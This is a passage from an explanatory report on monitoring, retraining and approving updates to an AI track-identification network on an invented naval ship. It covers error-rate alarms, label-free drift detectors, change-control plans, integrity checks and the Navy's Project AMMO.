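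Reviewers also have to be paid. Kroll and Berzins note that correct answers are rarely available for a model in use, and that many commercial systems depend on large numbers of workers to label operational data. Owners are tempted to cut back this work because of the expense.

### A monthly alarm

The invented ship records about 3,000 neutral tracks a month. Suppose the shore team picks tracks at random until it has identified 500 neutral aircraft, then counts how many of them the network labelled hostile. At an error rate of 0.1%, the team should find an average of 0.5 errors a month. If the average is *λ*, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors is approximately:

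*e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

If an average of 0.5 errors are found per month, the chances of finding none, one and two in a given month are about 61%, 30% and 8%. Three or more therefore occur by chance in only about 1.4% of months. The next table compares three alarm levels.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms at a 0.1% error rate | Months with an alarm at 0.3% | Months with an alarm at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
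| 2 errors | 9% of months | 44% | 71% |
| 3 errors | 1.4% | 19% | 46% |
| 4 errors | 0.2% | 7% | 24% |

With an alarm at three errors, one ship would have a false alarm about every six years, and a fleet of ten ships would have one about every seven months. The alarm would take just over two months on average to detect a rise in the error rate to 0.5%, and about five months to detect a rise to 0.3%, the old rules' error rate.

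The team could detect the change faster by investigating every track labelled hostile. Any neutral aircraft wrongly labelled hostile would be among these tracks, and there are few of them in peacetime. With 3,000 neutral tracks in the month, the team would expect to find about three errors at a rate of 0.1% and about 15 at 0.5%. An alarm set at eight errors would go off falsely in about 1.2% of months at the lower rate and correctly in 98% of months at the higher one. This method doesn't work for missiles labelled neutral, because they would be hidden among thousands of correct labels.

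The programme should decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm. Three errors in 500 tracks is a measured rate of 0.6%, twice that of the old rules, so the ship could return to those rules while engineers investigate.

### Errors that nobody discovers

These calculations assume that the team finds every error in the tracks it checks. In practice, an aircraft may leave before anyone identifies it, an operator may refuse an engagement without recording that the label was wrong, or a reviewer may accept a wrong label from the network.

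If the team finds only one error in five, a network with an error rate of 0.5% would appear to have a rate of 0.1%, and the three-error alarm would sound in only 1.4% of months. Fewer reported errors can be a bad sign, because operators who trust the network more will question fewer of its labels.

The programme can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by mixing in old tracks whose identities are known but whose labels are wrong. If reviewers catch eight of 20 such tracks, they probably find about 40% of the real errors too, provided the real ones are no harder to spot.

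### Detectors that need no true labels

Engineers who lack correct answers to check a model against often watch for changes in its inputs instead. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, warn that such changes correlate only weakly with a loss of performance. If the number of airliners near the invented ship tripled, the inputs would change a lot, but the network might label airliners just as accurately as before. A short radar gap in each track might barely change the average inputs but still cause many wrong labels.

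The right response to a change also depends on its cause. Suppose the share of aircraft recorded as sending no friend-or-foe reply rises from 5% to 15%. This may call for retraining the AI if more aircraft are failing to reply, or for a repair if the ship's receiver is faulty.

Leest and colleagues showed this difficulty using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. They tried two methods of estimating current performance from older, labelled data. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble current ones, which is suitable when the customers have changed. Optimal transport matches current cases to old ones and keeps the old labels, which is suitable when the data was recorded incorrectly. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and misses.

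| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault in the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption about the cause was right. When both changes happened together, assuming that performance had not changed gave a better estimate than either method. Leest and colleagues propose recording faults inside the data system, then reproducing both kinds of change on labelled data. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, which used real data with simulated faults. The invented ship could likewise store the condition of its equipment with every track.

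*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor that looks for disagreement instead. Developers train the model with a special final layer that can produce many slightly different sets of answers. Using familiar data, they repeatedly record how far the most different set departs from the model's normal answers. In service, the monitor takes the same measurement on new data and sounds an alarm if the result is higher than, for example, 95% of the recorded values.

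Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method ignores harmless changes under certain assumptions. It needs no training data on board and little computing power, which helps on a ship. But a weekly check at the 95% level would produce two or three false alarms a year, and the contractor would have to include the special layer from the start. All the sets of answers also come from the same training, so they could all give an unfamiliar drone the same wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on medical data and images, not on military sensors.

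Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that the assumptions behind label-free methods are hard to validate and that such methods usually need many samples. They combine a small number of true labels with a second model's guesses. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

error rate the second model finds on unchecked tracks + (error rate people find on checked tracks − error rate the second model finds on those same tracks)

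Suppose a second model on shore finds errors on 0.4% of the invented ship's unchecked tracks. It finds errors on 0.6% of the checked tracks, where people find them on 1.0%. The estimated error rate is 0.4% + (1.0% − 0.6%), or 0.8%. Even a poor second model doesn't bias the estimate, because the checked tracks correct for its mistakes. The method also limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many times the team checks.

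It can be slow to detect a rise in errors during a long deployment because it monitors the average error rate since monitoring began. If the ship's error rate was 0.1% for two years and then rose to 0.5%, the average would take eight months to reach 0.2%. The programme could restart the average at each deployment, but would then have to allow for false alarms in each one.

The ship's old rules are still on board, so they can serve as another detector. In the replay, the rules and the network disagreed on 66 of 20,000 neutral tracks, an average of 1.65 per 500. At that rate, six or more disagreements in 500 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The reviewers would know to examine those tracks first, although the disagreements would not show which version was wrong.

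### Treating each retraining as a new upgrade

Retraining produces a different network, so the error limits measured for the previous one no longer apply. Kroll and Berzins also warn of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that keeps learning in the field gets worse at cases that are rare or have not come up for a long time. The invented network should therefore not learn at sea. Retraining on shore can have a similar effect if the contractor uses mostly recent tracks. Before it approves each version, the Navy should replay its older recordings and look for negative flips.

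For each version, the programme should keep the weights, training data, labels, input-processing code, settings and test results, along with a list of the ships that use that version. The weights alone are not enough to reproduce a fault, because the same network would behave differently if the code around it switched from feet to metres.

The amount of review can depend on what changed.

| Change | Invented example | Review |
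|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | Tracks from last year's patrols in the same waters | Replay, tests of hard cases and a short shadow run |
| New traffic | A coast with many helicopters | The same, plus a new error limit for each affected group |
| New input, label, timing or display | A separate "drone" label | Full review, with a new hazard analysis and operator trial |
| Correction after a wrong engagement or an unexplained alarm | Retraining after the ship fires on a helicopter | Full review, including the cause |

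Each ship also needs a way to return to the previous version. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, a Pentagon guide for software developers, recommends being able to roll back models and AI-generated files. On the invented ship, the previous network should stay on board, and the crew should practise switching to it. Engineers must check that it still works with the current radar software.

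Reverting to the previous network undoes a bad update but does not help if conditions have changed. If an enemy has learned to imitate an airliner, the previous network may be as easy to fool as the new one. The old rules might work better, but only if the programme has kept them working and the operators remember the mistakes those rules typically make.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulation offers a way to avoid a full review of every update. The US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit a plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, their possible effects, and how the maker will develop, test and introduce them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. According to Brown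 and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application and includes a decision flowchart.

A plan for the invented ship could allow retraining on new tracks from the same waters if the new version made no more than five new errors on the Navy's reserved neutral tracks, recognised every missile that the approved version did, and labelled tracks no later than the approved version. The accepting official would agree to these limits before anyone was under pressure to release a particular update.

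The plan should compare each new version with the one the official first approved as well as with the latest. Otherwise, ten updates that each added 0.03 percentage points to the error rate could all pass as nearly unchanged while raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. The medical model is less suited to changes prompted by an enemy's tactics, because no one can plan for tactics they have not foreseen. Those changes should go to full review unless waiting for it is clearly more dangerous than going without it.

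### Checking the installed copy

An approved network can still be damaged on its way to the ship. Nagy and Miller give the example of a weapon update that a poor connection corrupted without the crew noticing. Nobody on board could then tell how likely the weapon was to malfunction. Further tests on shore would not reveal the problem, because the copy there is intact.

The shore team could compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the invented network's file, a number that changes if the file does, and send it separately. The ship's computer could then refuse to load a file that doesn't match. A matching fingerprint would show that the right file had arrived, but not that it worked properly on the ship's hardware, so the crew should also run a set of recorded tracks through the installed network and compare its scores with those from shore. If a fault changed 1% of labels, 200 tracks would include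 at least one changed label 87% of the time, and 500 tracks would do so 99% of the time. Comparing scores could also reveal smaller faults that have not yet changed a label.

### Project AMMO

The US Navy already updates models quickly in Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which helps underwater drones find mines. The Navy began the project in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The models pick out suspicious objects in sonar data, and sailors review the images. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that officials estimated the technology had halved the time it took to search the sea floor and that missions needed ten fewer sailors.

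Updates matter because a sandy sea floor looks different from a rocky one, and opponents change their mines and tactics. Officials told Bloomberg that the time needed to put a new model on the drones had fallen from six months to less than a week. The Navy can send the model when a drone surfaces, without taking the drone out of the water. *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, from the supplier Domino Data Lab, says that putting a new model on the drones takes six days and that retraining time also fell to six days, from 12 months. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a 97% cut in update time at an exercise in autumn 2023, which is consistent with a fall from six months to six days.

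In April 2026, while the United States was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino another contract worth up to $99.7 million. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*, quotes a company executive as saying that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year.

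Less is public about what the Navy checks before it sends out a new model. At the 2023 exercise, the team collected sensor data, trained models to recognise a wider range of threats and returned the models to the operators. Stone reports that the software lets the Navy monitor models in the field, identify failures and send corrections. A task-force commander quoted by Domino said the Navy remained confident in the models' performance. But these accounts give no detection rates, false-alarm rates or comparisons on older mines, which a reviewer would want in order to check whether a model retrained for Iranian mines still finds Russian ones.

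Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a request for research proposals, explains that abundant marine life makes the drones' target recognition less reliable in coastal waters. A drone may also give no sign that it has missed a mine. Domino's software also converts models into other formats for use on vehicles, so the Navy needs to test the converted copy.

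Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Navy adopted a strategy that uses "Mean Time to Effect", the time from raw data to an operational result, as its main measure of AI speed. A programme could improve this figure by sending out worse models sooner, so it should also report how long it takes to detect and withdraw a bad update.

### The September 2026 software procedures

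The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, applies the same emphasis on speed across the Pentagon. It covers software from office systems to the computers inside weapons, and directs teams to treat tests as continuous activities, "not final gates", and to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. Operational testers must accept automated test results and data from systems in use as evidence, provided the results and data are realistic enough.

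Some of the instruction's requirements would help the invented ship's programme. The department must set performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously during operation. The instruction leaves the benchmarks' values to each programme. Software requirements must address safety and ways to roll back a change. The software build process must protect software from tampering while it is created and distributed, and produce a verifiable history of each component.

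Other rules concern AI that writes software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers remain accountable for the code. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that developers at the Navy's Dahlgren weapons centre reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production. That rate suggests that their review is more than a formality, but it does not show how many faults remain in the code they accept.

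This kind of review suits the readable code around the invented network. To assess the retrained network itself, the reviewer would need the replay and test results instead.

The instruction's reference list includes neither MIL-STD-882E nor Directive 3000.09, although the directive requires weapon software to have appropriate system safety under MIL-STD-882E. A programme should not treat the delegation of software decisions as permission for a development team to accept a high mishap risk. The instruction also makes the software acquisition pathway the preferred way to buy software. Lugo and Davis found that this pathway's rules lack requirements for retraining data, so the contract would still have to supply those requirements.

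Faster updates can make a weapon safer when engineers have found a fault and know how to correct it. If the invented network's error rate rose to 0.5% and a retrained version could restore it to 0.1%, a six-month wait would cause 72 extra wrong hostile labels on each ship that kept using the faulty version. But updating faster does not speed up the collection of new evidence. One ship records about 600 neutral tracks in six days. Even if the new version labelled all of them correctly, the upper limit on its error rate would be 0.5% overall and about 5% for light aircraft and helicopters.

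Replay can fill part of this gap in minutes, and several ships can collect new tracks at once. Running operator trials and identifying unknown aircraft take longer, and automating the software process does not remove the need for either. A programme that wanted six-day updates would therefore have to prepare its reserved recordings, pass marks and plan for changes before the first update. It would also have to send any change outside that plan to a slower review.
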